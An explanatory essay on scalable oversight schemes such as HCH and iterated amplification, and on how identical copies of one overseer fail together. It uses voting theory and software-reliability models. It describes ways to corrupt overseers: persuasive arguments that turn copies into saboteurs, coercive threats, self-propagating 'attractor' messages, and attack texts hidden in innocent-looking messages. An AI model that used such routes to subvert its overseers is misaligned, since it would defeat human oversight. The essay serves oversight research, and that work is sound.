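# Correlated failures among identical copies of one human overseer

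## A tree of questions answered by copies of one person

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot efficiently judge for themselves. Most proposed methods share an idea that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as reducing harder problems to easier ones where human judgement can be relied on. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began publishing a very literal version of this idea. His method splits a hard question into small ones, puts each to a copy of one trusted person, and combines the answers.

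The overseer is that trusted person, or a model trained to imitate the person if the system relies on the model's answers. A call consists of asking an overseer one question and getting one answer back. A system of this kind may contain a billion calls, so a mistake that one person would make once in a lifetime can occur many times in a single run. The copies' mistakes may also be correlated, because if the person fails on some question, every copy who receives that question may fail in the same way.

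### One question, three subquestions

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, uses the multiplication 351 × 5019 as its example. Suppose the worker, H, has fifteen minutes and finds the problem too big to do in one step. She can split it into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of H, who sees her own question, any subquestions she has asked so far, and the answers to them. The three copies return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and the original H adds these up and replies 1,761,669. The copy given 300 × 5019 could have split her question again, for example by asking for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros to the answer.

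Amplification means combining many calls to an overseer in this way, so that together they can answer harder questions than one call can. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in January 2016, takes the idea to its limit. He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the tree.

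In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether such a tree ever stops. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nothing gets answered. If he answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated for him, the tree ends in questions small enough to answer directly. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each of them. The copy working on A finds that he needs Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy working on Aa sees how the proof goes and writes it down. Messages mostly travel up and down the tree, so the same lemma might come up in thousands of branches, and thousands of copies would prove it from scratch.

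### Why so many calls, and why one person

If every copy asks b subquestions and the tree has d levels, it contains 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) calls. A third commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries, which comes to 1,111,111,111 calls. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

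The tree needs many copies because each one works only briefly. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique printed with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky (2018) understood this limit to come from the training, which needs a great many worked examples. Nobody could collect enough of them if each took a person a month. Each simulated person therefore gets a day, and many of them must work together on anything that needs longer thought. In one of his illustrations, about a quadrillion messages pass through the tree.

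*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that aims for a similar result with a machine-learning model, since nobody can hire a billion copies of Hugh. A human H breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of a model X answer them, and H combines the answers. X then trains on the questions and H's final answers. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, H and X together can answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies of H", though the finished model contains no such team and may reach its answers in a very different way.

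In principle, a billion different people could fill the tree just as well as copies of one person. The argument for using one person is that it is possible to get to know them. Yudkowsky says an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the same alignment properties as the human, meaning whatever about that human's aims makes them safe to trust. He does not think this holds for a system trained to maximise a human's approval, since it may find ways to get approval without deserving it. Vetting many people is also hard, and he calls it a huge demand to find even 100 who are trustworthy enough to take part. Using one person also means that the copy who asks and the copy who answers have the same values.

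Yudkowsky doubts that having good people in every position guarantees a good result, because a crowd can carry out a computation that none of its members understands. Correlated failure is a separate problem that arises even if he is wrong, because a faithful copy has the person's blind spots as well as their character.

### Failure inputs, deterministic and random

A failure input is a question, exactly as worded, to which the overseer gives a harmful or badly wrong answer. The exact wording matters because a person who answers one phrasing badly may answer another acceptably. In Ought's scheme, the input also includes everything else in front of H, such as the subanswers she has already received, so two copies with the same question but different notes have different inputs. An overseer's failure set is the set of all that overseer's failure inputs.

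Some inputs in the set are mundane, such as a sum that H gets wrong. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) is concerned with more harmful ones, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail that turns the overseer who reads it against the system. A copy corrupted in this way might then try to pass the same text on to other copies.

A deterministic failure recurs every time the same overseer, in the same state, meets the same input. For example, in one puzzle a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Someone who says the ball costs ten pence will probably keep giving that answer until somebody explains that it costs five. A random failure occurs only some of the time on the same input. A tired person adding up a shopping bill might forget to carry a one, but would most likely get it right if given the same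 bill again.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the answers in Y. We can then write θ(x) for the probability that the overseer fails on question x. A deterministic failure has θ(x) = 1, while the shopping bill might have θ(x) = 0.02. Plenty of questions presumably lie in between, including some that a person gets wrong most of the time but not always, so whether a failure counts as deterministic is a matter of degree.

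Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, lists sickness, tiredness, hurry, stress and manipulation among the things that make human error more likely. He writes that some of these tend to produce mostly random errors, while manipulation may produce directed, predictable ones. By that reasoning, the failures somebody intends, which are the worst ones, are also among the most likely to repeat.

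### Three meanings of "copy"

Whether two copies fail identically depends on what a copy is, and writers on amplification use the word for at least three different things.

In the strictest sense, a copy is an exact snapshot of the overseer's complete state, saved once and restored before every question. HCH needs something like this. Rafael Harth, another commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, notes that time would have to stop for each person while the copies below worked out their answers. Ought says that one cannot store a human's state and resume from it several times. Saving and restoring state is routine for software. One of Irving's protocols takes a snapshot of an AI agent and resets it after each query, so that nothing carries over to the next.

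Restored snapshots fail identically if their state is the same, their input is exactly the same, and no noise enters between question and answer. Under those conditions, no failures are random. For example, a snapshot taken late in the evening also saves the person's tiredness. If that tiredness makes them forget to carry a one when adding up a bill, every restored copy will make the same mistake on that bill.

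A copy can also be the same person on different days. This is the closest we can get to copying a living human, but it breaks the first condition. The person may be more or less tired or hungry, may have spent the morning on a different problem, and may remember the question from last time. Their stable traits persist, such as beliefs, habits of reasoning, gaps in education, and susceptibility to certain kinds of argument. So the person will fall for the bat-and-ball puzzle on both Monday and Thursday, but will not usually make the same slip on the shopping bill both days. Their failure set also changes over time, because the puzzle drops out once someone has explained it to them.

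Lastly, a copy can be a trained model that imitates the person. Christiano and colleagues train a model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would finally answer, so that H need not be present for every call. Christiano had earlier defined a version of HCH for a prediction algorithm P, in which every answer is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting the same system. Each run of the model is a copy of every other run, and for this purpose it is as good as a snapshot, because runs with the same trained parameters, the same text and no randomness in word choice should fail identically. The model is a much looser copy of the person. It may have learned some of the person's errors, missed others, and added errors of its own, so its failure set is not the person's.

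How much that looseness matters depends on its form. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano but a little duller. He would not be comfortable with one if all he knew was that people could not tell it from a human, since it might differ in ways that people cannot detect. A model's failure set is also fixed only between updates. Christiano and colleagues have to keep updating H′ during training because the subanswers it must respond to keep changing, and any update may remove some failure inputs and create others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists shared weights, data and training among the reasons why the outputs of AI systems doing safety research may be more correlated than those of human researchers.

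Practical shortcuts can turn a random failure into a deterministic one. Ought suggests storing each of H's answers and reusing it whenever the same input recurs, which saves a lot of work. But if H made a mistake because she was tired, every later call with that input will return the same mistake.

### Two consequences

Copies cannot check one another on a deterministic failure input. Suppose the lemma mentioned earlier comes up in five thousand branches. If Hugh gets the proof wrong at random, one time in a thousand, about five copies will get it wrong, and comparing them with the rest would reveal the problem. If the question as worded is a deterministic failure input for Hugh, all five thousand copies will give the same wrong answer. This is why Irving's post says that a system can correct for random errors by sampling the human often enough, but has to ask different questions to get around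 a systematic one.

The failure set also stays fixed as long as the overseer doesn't change. Saunders observes that if the overseer only sees inputs from a finite list, one could record the human's response to every item and replace the human with a lookup table. He was describing what such an overseer can accomplish, but the point also applies to failures. The failure set is the rows that hold bad answers, and in principle someone could find them by checking the table before the system ran. An attacker who found one first could use it every time.

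In practice nobody has the table, so Irving proposes a weaker assumption, that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. He warns that the measured fraction depends on the mix of questions. A person may be wrong on very few of the questions people normally meet, but a trained system asks its overseer a quite different mix, and the overseer could be wrong on most of it.

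## Ten copies shown the same argument

Christiano uses himself as the overseer in an example that separates failures a group can outvote from failures it can't. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. On every other day he is corrigible, meaning cooperative and honest towards the people in charge, and willing to let them correct him. If ten copies of him work together and their urges arise independently, the chance that at least one copy is destructive on a given day is about one in 100,000. The chance that two or more are destructive is about one in 22 billion, so when one copy is destructive, the other nine can almost always overrule him.

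If a clever argument would convince one copy of Christiano to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies produces ten saboteurs. The urge has θ(x) = 0.000001 for every question x, whereas θ(x) = 1 for any question that contains the argument.

Christiano separates two problems, which he calls reliability amplification and security amplification. Reliability amplification combines overseers that fail occasionally and at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification combines overseers into a group that is harder to break with a chosen input than any single member. He uses "attack" to mean an input that stops an overseer from cooperating.

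### Three agents and a vote

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a method for reliability amplification, because splitting questions into parts makes an unreliable overseer even less reliable. Suppose each copy is wrong one time in a hundred, and an answer is good only if all ten of its subanswers are good. The answer will be bad about 10 per cent of the time. If a bigger question depends on ten such answers, its answer will be bad about 63 per cent of the time.

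His method draws three agents at random from a pool in which a fraction ε are bad. The three talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If ε is 1 per cent, two or more of the three are bad about 0.03 per cent of the time, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. Exactly one is bad about 3 per cent of the time. If the group chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one in a third of those cases and fail 1 per cent of the time overall, which is no better than a single agent. The method therefore depends on whether two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always can, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², which is the best case. If the group still picks the bad proposal one time in ten, the rate falls only from 1 per cent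 to about a third of a per cent. Christiano thinks a constant-factor reduction like this is more likely than the best case.

Good agents may fail to recognise each other because a hard question can have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking among the hundred at random. If agents with good answers cannot agree, the bad answer may be impossible to tell from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

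Voting theory has a similar condition. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group of independent voters will almost certainly reach the right decision by majority if each voter is right more often than not. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), Everaere and colleagues extended the theorem to approval voting in 2010, assuming that voters are more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one. An argument that convinces every copy to approve a wrong option breaks that assumption.

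In other respects, copies of one person suit the method well. Christiano requires the agents to have roughly equal abilities, since a malicious superintelligence would have far too much influence over two friendly humans. Copies meet this requirement because they are identical. He also worries that in tasks with many steps, choosing one agent's first move commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands, so the others can't carry on if that agent later fails. Copies can probably pick up each other's plans more easily than strangers can.

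### Where a random failure would come from

A commenter on the 2016 post objected that the method assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If an agent is very likely to fail on some question, voting makes failure even more likely. For example, if three agents each independently fail on a question 90 per cent of the time, a majority will fail about 97 per cent of the time.

The commenter recognised this as the problem of security amplification, but asked what would cause a random failure. An agent that turns against the project would presumably do so because of something it had read. If the agents only see inputs too small to corrupt them, they should never turn, and there would be no ε to reduce.

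In Christiano's formal definition, we draw a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The definition doesn't explain where ε comes from. He confirmed in the comments that a well-behaved agent has to behave well on all inputs, so whether an agent is bad depends on the draw, not on the question. θ(x) therefore can't be greater than ε for any x, which rules out deterministic failure inputs.

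Consulting one person on ten different days is something like taking ten random draws, but ten copies of one snapshot all share a single draw. The same is true of copies of a trained model if ε, the chance of failure, comes from the training. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a hostile model. Ten copies of a model from a bad run would all be hostile, and a vote could help only if the ten models came from separate runs. Another commenter made the same point, that three identical agents can't be usefully combined.

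### Making the simplest attack more complex

Voting doesn't help when the same argument corrupts all ten copies, so Christiano's approach to security amplification is to keep any copy from seeing a whole attack. In one of his 2016 examples, an overseer fails badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group can handle a message containing it by giving each word to a different copy, who answers questions about that word alone. Other copies work out what the sentence means from those answers, so nobody reads the three words in a row. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random. Christiano concedes that the method can't protect an overseer who fails on a phrase as common as "one more". He later added a note to the post saying that this technique, which he calls meta-execution, can't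 work on its own.

In a later post he generalized the idea. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. He hopes that k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, so that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all too simple to be attacks. The group splits any question of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces simpler than kᴬ, which are safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Building a group out of such groups should raise that complexity again, until no feasible attack remains.

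To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking a question at random, using any strategy he might choose without malice. He might type a random string or think of something that happened to him. Half the time, he would think of some other question and take a subquestion that comes up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

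In base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 1,024 times has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion times has a complexity of about 30 bits.

Splitting can lower complexity because many different questions lead to the same subquestion. "When did this happen?" might come up in deciding whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′, and each has N subquestions, then

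μ(Q′) > (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The 2 is there because the process takes a subquestion only half the time. Suppose N is 16 and a hundred equally likely questions lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 1.6 bits simpler. If only twenty questions lead to Q′, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. The break-even point is 32 questions, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about the question it came from.

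The argument needs all of the following:

- a procedure for splitting questions
- a suitable definition of complexity
- a reason to think that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to think that every question below k⁰ is safe
- a reason to think that a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible

The definition of complexity looks weakest. Christiano says there is "no way that this is the right definition" and expects a better one exists. One problem is that k measures how many questions you would have to draw from μ to hit an attack, but an attacker doesn't have to draw from μ. Someone who knew the overseer well, or had a good model of them to experiment on, might find a 60-bit attack in far fewer than 2⁶⁰ attempts.

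The definition also counts questions as simple if they are likely to come up, and a common question can still be dangerous. The bat-and-ball puzzle is short and famous, so it presumably has low complexity, yet many people get it wrong. That puzzle isn't an attack, but the definition of k doesn't rule out simple questions that are. Christiano would check for these by testing the overseer on a very large number of simple questions. With identical copies, one missed failure input could do a lot of damage, because splitting sends the tree back to the same common questions. Suppose the tree makes a quadrillion calls and uses only the billion most common questions. Each question then comes up a million times on average, and if one is a deterministic failure input, the copies fail on it every time.

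The splitting procedure also makes the group less capable. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the group translates badly, and after enough splitting it may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts losing some abilities and hopes that the group can still learn to use outside expertise well.

A group of corrigible members may not itself be corrigible. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions look harmless, but together they could produce a system that pursues its own idea of the user's values instead of deferring to the user. Another commenter pointed out that a chosen input might make the whole system run an arbitrary computation even though no single copy saw anything that could corrupt it.

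Christiano also describes an argument that splitting might never defeat. It convinces him, and when he looks at a summary of how he evaluated it, he still thinks he was right to be convinced. He reaches the same conclusion from a summary of that second evaluation, and so on. However many rounds of security amplification were run, finding a successful attack would then be no harder than finding this argument. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and he suspects that an argument that survived so much checking might be convincing for good reasons. But copies of one person would check it against that person's own standards, so if those standards are flawed, the argument could pass every check and still be wrong.

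### Questions that could turn a researcher

A philosophy PhD student has written an essay on what attacks on the person in HCH might look like. The student calls them adversarial questions, meaning questions that change a researcher's goals so much that the researcher stops answering in good faith.

The essay divides adversarial questions into three classes. The first is convincing ideological arguments, which clearly exist, since political texts have led many people to abandon their old goals and recruit others. The student thinks a carefully chosen researcher who has been warned and is in a professional frame of mind would mostly resist them.

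Credible threats worry the student more. Suppose a copy of the researcher uses a theorem prover in his work, and it returns a valid proof that many simulations of him will be tortured unless he obeys. He looks for a mistake and finds none. The student knows of nobody who has met a convincing argument of this kind, but a level-headed researcher might well give in to one.

The remaining class covers any other text that would have this effect, including apparent nonsense that affects the reader the way flashing lights affect someone with epilepsy. The student's main argument that such texts exist is the sheer number of possible texts. With only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10⁴⁰¹ strings of 280 characters. Humans have read a minuscule fraction of them, and natural selection did not make the brain provably secure against the rest. The student argues that it would be remarkable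 if we had already come across the most powerful ones.

This makes it plausible that at least one such text exists, but it isn't evidence of how common such texts are. A tree that made a quadrillion calls would also encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The student agrees that dangerous texts are hard to find by chance, and is more concerned about copies finding one by running powerful search programs. A commenter added that an adversary outside the system could run the search and hide the result in an innocent-looking message. The student replied that the essay assumed no AI-assisted adversaries had access to HCH.

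The essay proposes having extra copies read other copies' transcripts and remove any copy that seems to have turned. This should work well against a copy that turned at random, but it is less promising against a shared flaw, because the reviewer is the same person and the transcript may contain the argument that turned the first copy. The essay also proposes a rulebook that forbids unrestricted searches and tells copies to decline political questions. If the rulebook works, a shared flaw matters less, because the same rule keeps the argument away from every copy. But a commenter doubted that a model trained on someone who obeyed the rules would still obey them when it met stronger reasons for breaking them than any in its training.

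### Patterns that repair themselves

The student's essay had compared adversarial questions to adversarial examples, inputs that mislead a machine-learning model, often because someone has subtly altered them. Another commenter said that adversarial examples are almost impossible to get rid of but probably won't come up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them, and thought attractors were a better model. In HCH, an attractor is a set of messages such that a person who receives one tends to write another from the set. For example, a copy who reads something very sad might write something very sad, which then has the same effect on the next copy.

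A pattern can only last if it survives small changes as copies pass it on. The commenter says that flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing them on would make a terrible attractor, because people would copy the lights imperfectly and nothing would correct the errors. A gloomy mood would last better, because if one copy writes something slightly less gloomy than usual, the next may still read it gloomily and write something as sad as before. The commenter expects the strongest attractors to look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11". This persuaded the student that adversarial examples would matter less than the essay had suggested, so long as nobody creates an adversary inside HCH.

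The commenter also calls HCH a psychological monoculture, and expects this to make its attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy who receives a gloomy message has a 90 per cent chance of passing the gloom on. The gloom will last ten steps about 35 per cent of the time. If every second copy in the chain is replaced by a more cheerful person, who passes it on only 30 per cent of the time, that falls to about 0.14 per cent. The same applies to an unproductive way of thinking about a problem, if the person was stuck in one when copied.

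If the main danger is a rare text, its exact wording probably matters, and rephrasing the question might protect all ten copies. Making sure that nobody is searching for such texts would also help a great deal. Neither precaution helps much against an attractor, which can persist when the question is reworded and can arise without anyone looking for it. Testing the overseer on one question at a time could also miss an attractor, since each answer might be only slightly worse than the one before.

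But the commenter also thought attractors would be easier to remove than adversarial examples, because changing the system can eliminate them. One possible change is to use more than one person. In the discussion of the commenter's post on HCH, someone suggested filling HCH with a community of AI safety researchers who could talk to each other on a forum.

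## How much a majority vote reduces failures

Different people get different questions wrong, so a vote among them can correct mistakes that a vote among identical copies can't. How many it corrects depends on how often the voters get the same question wrong. Software engineers worked out how to calculate this in the 1980s, while considering whether systems such as flight control should run several programs at once and take a majority vote on their outputs.

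Checking a calculation by doing it twice is an old idea that began with people. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage was probably the first person to recommend using two computers, by which he meant two human beings. Engineers later applied the principle to machines. Hardware components mostly fail because they wear out, and three pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, so spare pumps protect well against failure.

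Programs don't wear out, and Littlewood and colleagues explain that their failures are deterministic, so spare copies of the same program give no protection. Engineers therefore have separate teams write different programs for the same job. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how reliable a vote among such programs would be if some inputs were harder than others.

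### Vote first, then average

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on input x. If we replace programs with overseers, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen overseer fails on question x.

Suppose we pick three overseers at random and ask them all the same question. The vote fails if two or three of them fail, which happens with probability

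3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³.

If θ is 0.1, the vote fails 2.8 per cent of the time. With any odd number N of voters, the vote fails when at least (N + 1)/2 of them do, so the general formula is

P(N) = average over x of P(Binomial(N, θ(x)) ≥ (N + 1)/2).

Binomial(N, θ(x)) is the number of failures among N voters who each fail with probability θ(x). The average weights each question by how often it comes up.

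Averaging θ(x) first and putting the average failure rate, p, into the formula for the vote can make a vote look much better than it is. Engineers used this shortcut for hardware. For example, suppose half of the questions never cause a failure, and 20 per cent of overseers fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 10 per cent, so the shortcut gives a failure rate of 2.8 per cent for votes. The actual rate is 5.2 per cent, because votes never fail on the easy questions and fail 10.4 per cent of the time on the hard ones.

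One of Eckhardt and Lee's examples shows how much the assumption of independent failures can overstate the benefit of voting. In their hypothetical population of programs, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 per cent of programs to fail. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but the correct calculation gives a factor of about 100. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that independence would imply. No input is especially hard, since at least 90 per cent of programs get each one right.

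### Two overseers failing together

The same reasoning shows when failures are independent. On a given question, two overseers picked at random both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the questions, that becomes

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much it differs from one question to another. If the two failed independently, the probability would be p². The variance is therefore the whole of the difference.

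Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another each lands tails 60 per cent of the time. If we pick a condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent overall, both would land tails 25 per cent of the time. They do so 26 per cent of the time because the condition affects them both, even though neither coin influences the other. The extra percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails between the two conditions.

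Failures are independent if and only if the variance of θ is zero, meaning that θ has the same value on practically every question. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant θ unlikely in most applications. It would be odd for human overseers, who would have to be exactly as likely to fail on a philosophical puzzle as on 2 + 2. Failures can be dependent even when they are rare. If most questions are easy and a few are very hard, most failures will fall on the same few questions.

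When failures are rare, even a weak correlation makes joint failures much more common. The correlation between two overseers' failures is Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each fails on one question in a million and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail with probability 10⁻¹², or once in a trillion questions. With a correlation of 0.01, which many studies would treat as negligible, the variance is about 10⁻⁸ and both fail about once in 100 million questions, which is 10,000 times as often.

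If one overseer fails on a question, the chance that the second also fails on it is still one in a million with no correlation, but about one in a hundred with a correlation of 0.01.

### One person on many days, or many people on one question

θ(x) can have two meanings here, depending on where the voters come from. It can be the chance that one particular person fails on x, taken over repeated occasions, in which case the voters are that person on different days. Or it can be the proportion of a population who fail on x, in which case the voters are different people. Eckhardt and Lee had the second meaning in mind, but the formula works for both.

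One person can be much more likely to fail twice than two different people are to both fail. Suppose 40 per cent of people give the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, ten pence, and nobody changes their answer. The probability of a wrong answer, θ, is then 0.4 for the population but either 0 or 1 for any one person, so asking the same person again is useless. Two different people picked at random both get it wrong 16 per cent of the time, whereas one person picked at random and asked twice gets it wrong both times 40 per cent of the time.

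On average, two people picked at random fail together no more often than one person picked at random fails twice. This is because the population's θ is the average of its members' values, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The two rates are equal only if everyone in the population has the same θ on practically every question.

A majority vote among different people reduces failures only when most people would answer correctly. If 40 per cent of people get the puzzle wrong, the majority of 101 different people is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, while copies of one randomly chosen person are all wrong together 40 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people wrongly say ten pence, the copies are wrong 60 per cent of the time, but the majority of 101 different people is wrong 98 per cent of the time.

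### Failures that every voter shares

We rarely know θ for every question, so it helps to have a simpler description. Reliability engineers have one for what they call common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a "beta factor" model that divides a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

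Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

A component's failures can be divided into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group at once. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators that each fail to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If 5 per cent of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, both fail about six times in 10,000.

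For overseers, β is the shared fraction, the part of the average failure rate p that comes from questions on which all the overseers fail together. A fraction βp of questions have θ = 1, and on the others θ is tiny and nearly constant. Adding voters cannot bring the failure rate below βp, so a vote can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1/β. If β is 1 per cent, the maximum reduction is a factor of 100.

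The beta factor model leaves out cases where some members of the group fail together and others don't. Partly for this reason, most operators of American nuclear plants have replaced it with models that have more parameters. The NRC still considers the beta factor model useful when data on common-cause failures is scarce, as it is for human overseers.

The omission can matter in a vote of three, because two failures are enough to lose it. Compare two sets of overseers who each fail on one question in a million, with a correlation of about 0.01 in both cases:

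- In one set, β is 1 per cent, so everyone fails on one question in 100 million. In a billion questions, about ten votes of three will fail. With five voters, about ten will still fail.
- In the other, θ is 0.01 on one question in 10,000 and zero on the rest. About thirty votes of three will fail, but with five voters only about one will.

These overseers are hypothetical, but the arithmetic illustrates why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture everything that matters. Adding voters helps with a more common question that one person in a hundred gets wrong, but not with a rare question that everybody gets wrong. The effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters who would provide as much information as a correlated panel, also reduces the pattern of failures to one number.

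### A billion questions

The table below applies the formula to five invented patterns of failure. In every row, a single overseer fails on average on one question in a million, or about 1,000 in a billion. The numbers are expected values under these assumptions, and nobody has measured θ for a real overseer in this way.

| How the failures are spread | Chance that a second overseer fails where the first did | Failed votes of 3 | Failed votes of 9 | Failed votes of 101 |
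|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is the same for every question | 1 in a million | 0.003 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| β = 1% | about 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| θ = 0.4 on 2.5 questions per million | 40% | 880 | 666 | 52 |
| θ = 1 on 1 question per million (deterministic failures) | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| θ = 0.6 on 1.67 questions per million | 60% | 1,080 | 1,222 | 1,632 |

In the first row, a vote of three cuts failures by a factor of more than 300,000, to about 0.003 per run, or one failed vote in every 300 runs of the billion-question tree. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, we should expect ten failed votes in every run. For shared failures to be as rare as 0.003 per run, β would have to be about three in a million. Anyone relying on a vote of three to make failures this rare therefore needs to know that almost none are shared.

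In the row where θ is 0.4, a vote of three helps little. An overseer can fail on 2,500 of the billion questions, and a vote of three lowers the probability of failure on each from 0.4 to 0.352, which reduces the expected number of failures from 1,000 to 880. Reducing it to about 52 takes 101 voters, and each extra voter requires another billion calls.

An ordinary test can't distinguish these patterns because it establishes only the average failure rate, which is the same in every row. It would also require asking a person a lot of questions. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system has to get through about 4,600 trials without a failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than one input in 1,000. By the same rule, a limit of one in a million takes about 4.6 million trials.

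A more useful test, based on the second column, is to take questions on which one overseer has failed and put them to other overseers. If the others fail on 40 per cent of these questions, failures are clearly not independent. Finding enough failures to start with is difficult, because an overseer in the table fails once in a million questions. Eckhardt and Lee had little such data even for programs, though an experiment with 27 programs soon provided some.

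### When more voters make things worse

In the last row of the table, a majority vote does worse than a single overseer, and adding overseers makes it worse still. The majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly be right if fewer than half of overseers fail on a question (θ < 0.5), and almost certainly wrong if more than half do. At θ = 0.5, the vote fails half the time, regardless of the panel's size.

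Three voters reduce a failure probability of 0.4 to 0.352 and raise one of 0.6 to 0.648, a change of 0.048 in each case. Eckhardt and Lee use this symmetry to prove that a vote does at least as well as a single program if questions with θ above 0.5 are no more common than questions the same distance below it. Voting therefore helps, or at least does no harm, when θ is never above 0.5. It can also help overall when some questions violate these conditions.

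A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that voting helps. With independent failures, voting helps whenever p is below one half, which is Condorcet's condition. In the last row of the table, p is one in a million, and voting still makes things worse. Condorcet's condition has to hold for each question separately, and a billion questions can easily have a low average failure rate even if a thousand of them don't meet the condition.

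As the number of voters grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the fraction of questions with θ above 0.5, plus half the fraction with θ exactly 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, this limit is five in a million, and no number of programs can get below it. In another, the failure rate falls until there are seven programs and then starts to rise.

A mixture of easier and harder questions can produce this turning point. Suppose a single overseer is expected to fail 1,000 times, half on questions with θ = 0.1 and half on questions with θ = 0.6. The expected number of failed votes falls to 680 with three voters, 612 with five and 605 with seven, then rises to 616 with nine and approaches 833 as more voters are added. The first few added voters eliminate most of the failures on the easier questions, while later ones mainly make failure on the harder questions more likely.

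When an overseer is usually wrong about a question, a majority vote among copies is nearly always wrong about it, so it would be better to pick one copy's answer at random. But nobody can tell from the votes alone which questions these are. If 101 copies split 61 to 40, θ might be about 0.4 or about 0.6, depending on which side is right. Someone could still take the split as a warning and examine the question further. If identical copies failed deterministically, they would all give the same wrong answer, and there would be no such warning.

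### Agreement and correctness

The threshold of one half applies to votes that need more than half the panel. When there are several possible answers, we could instead accept the most popular one. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) analyses this rule and gives an example with eleven programs and three possible outputs. Five programs give the right answer and three give each of the wrong ones, so the right answer has the most votes even though it is one short of a majority.

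If voters fail independently and all wrong answers are equally likely, adding voters helps as long as each voter is right more than 1/r of the time, where r is the number of possible answers. With three possible answers, voters can be wrong almost two thirds of the time and the group can still be right. On a single question, we can make the failures independent by drawing the voters separately, but the wrong answers are often not equally likely.

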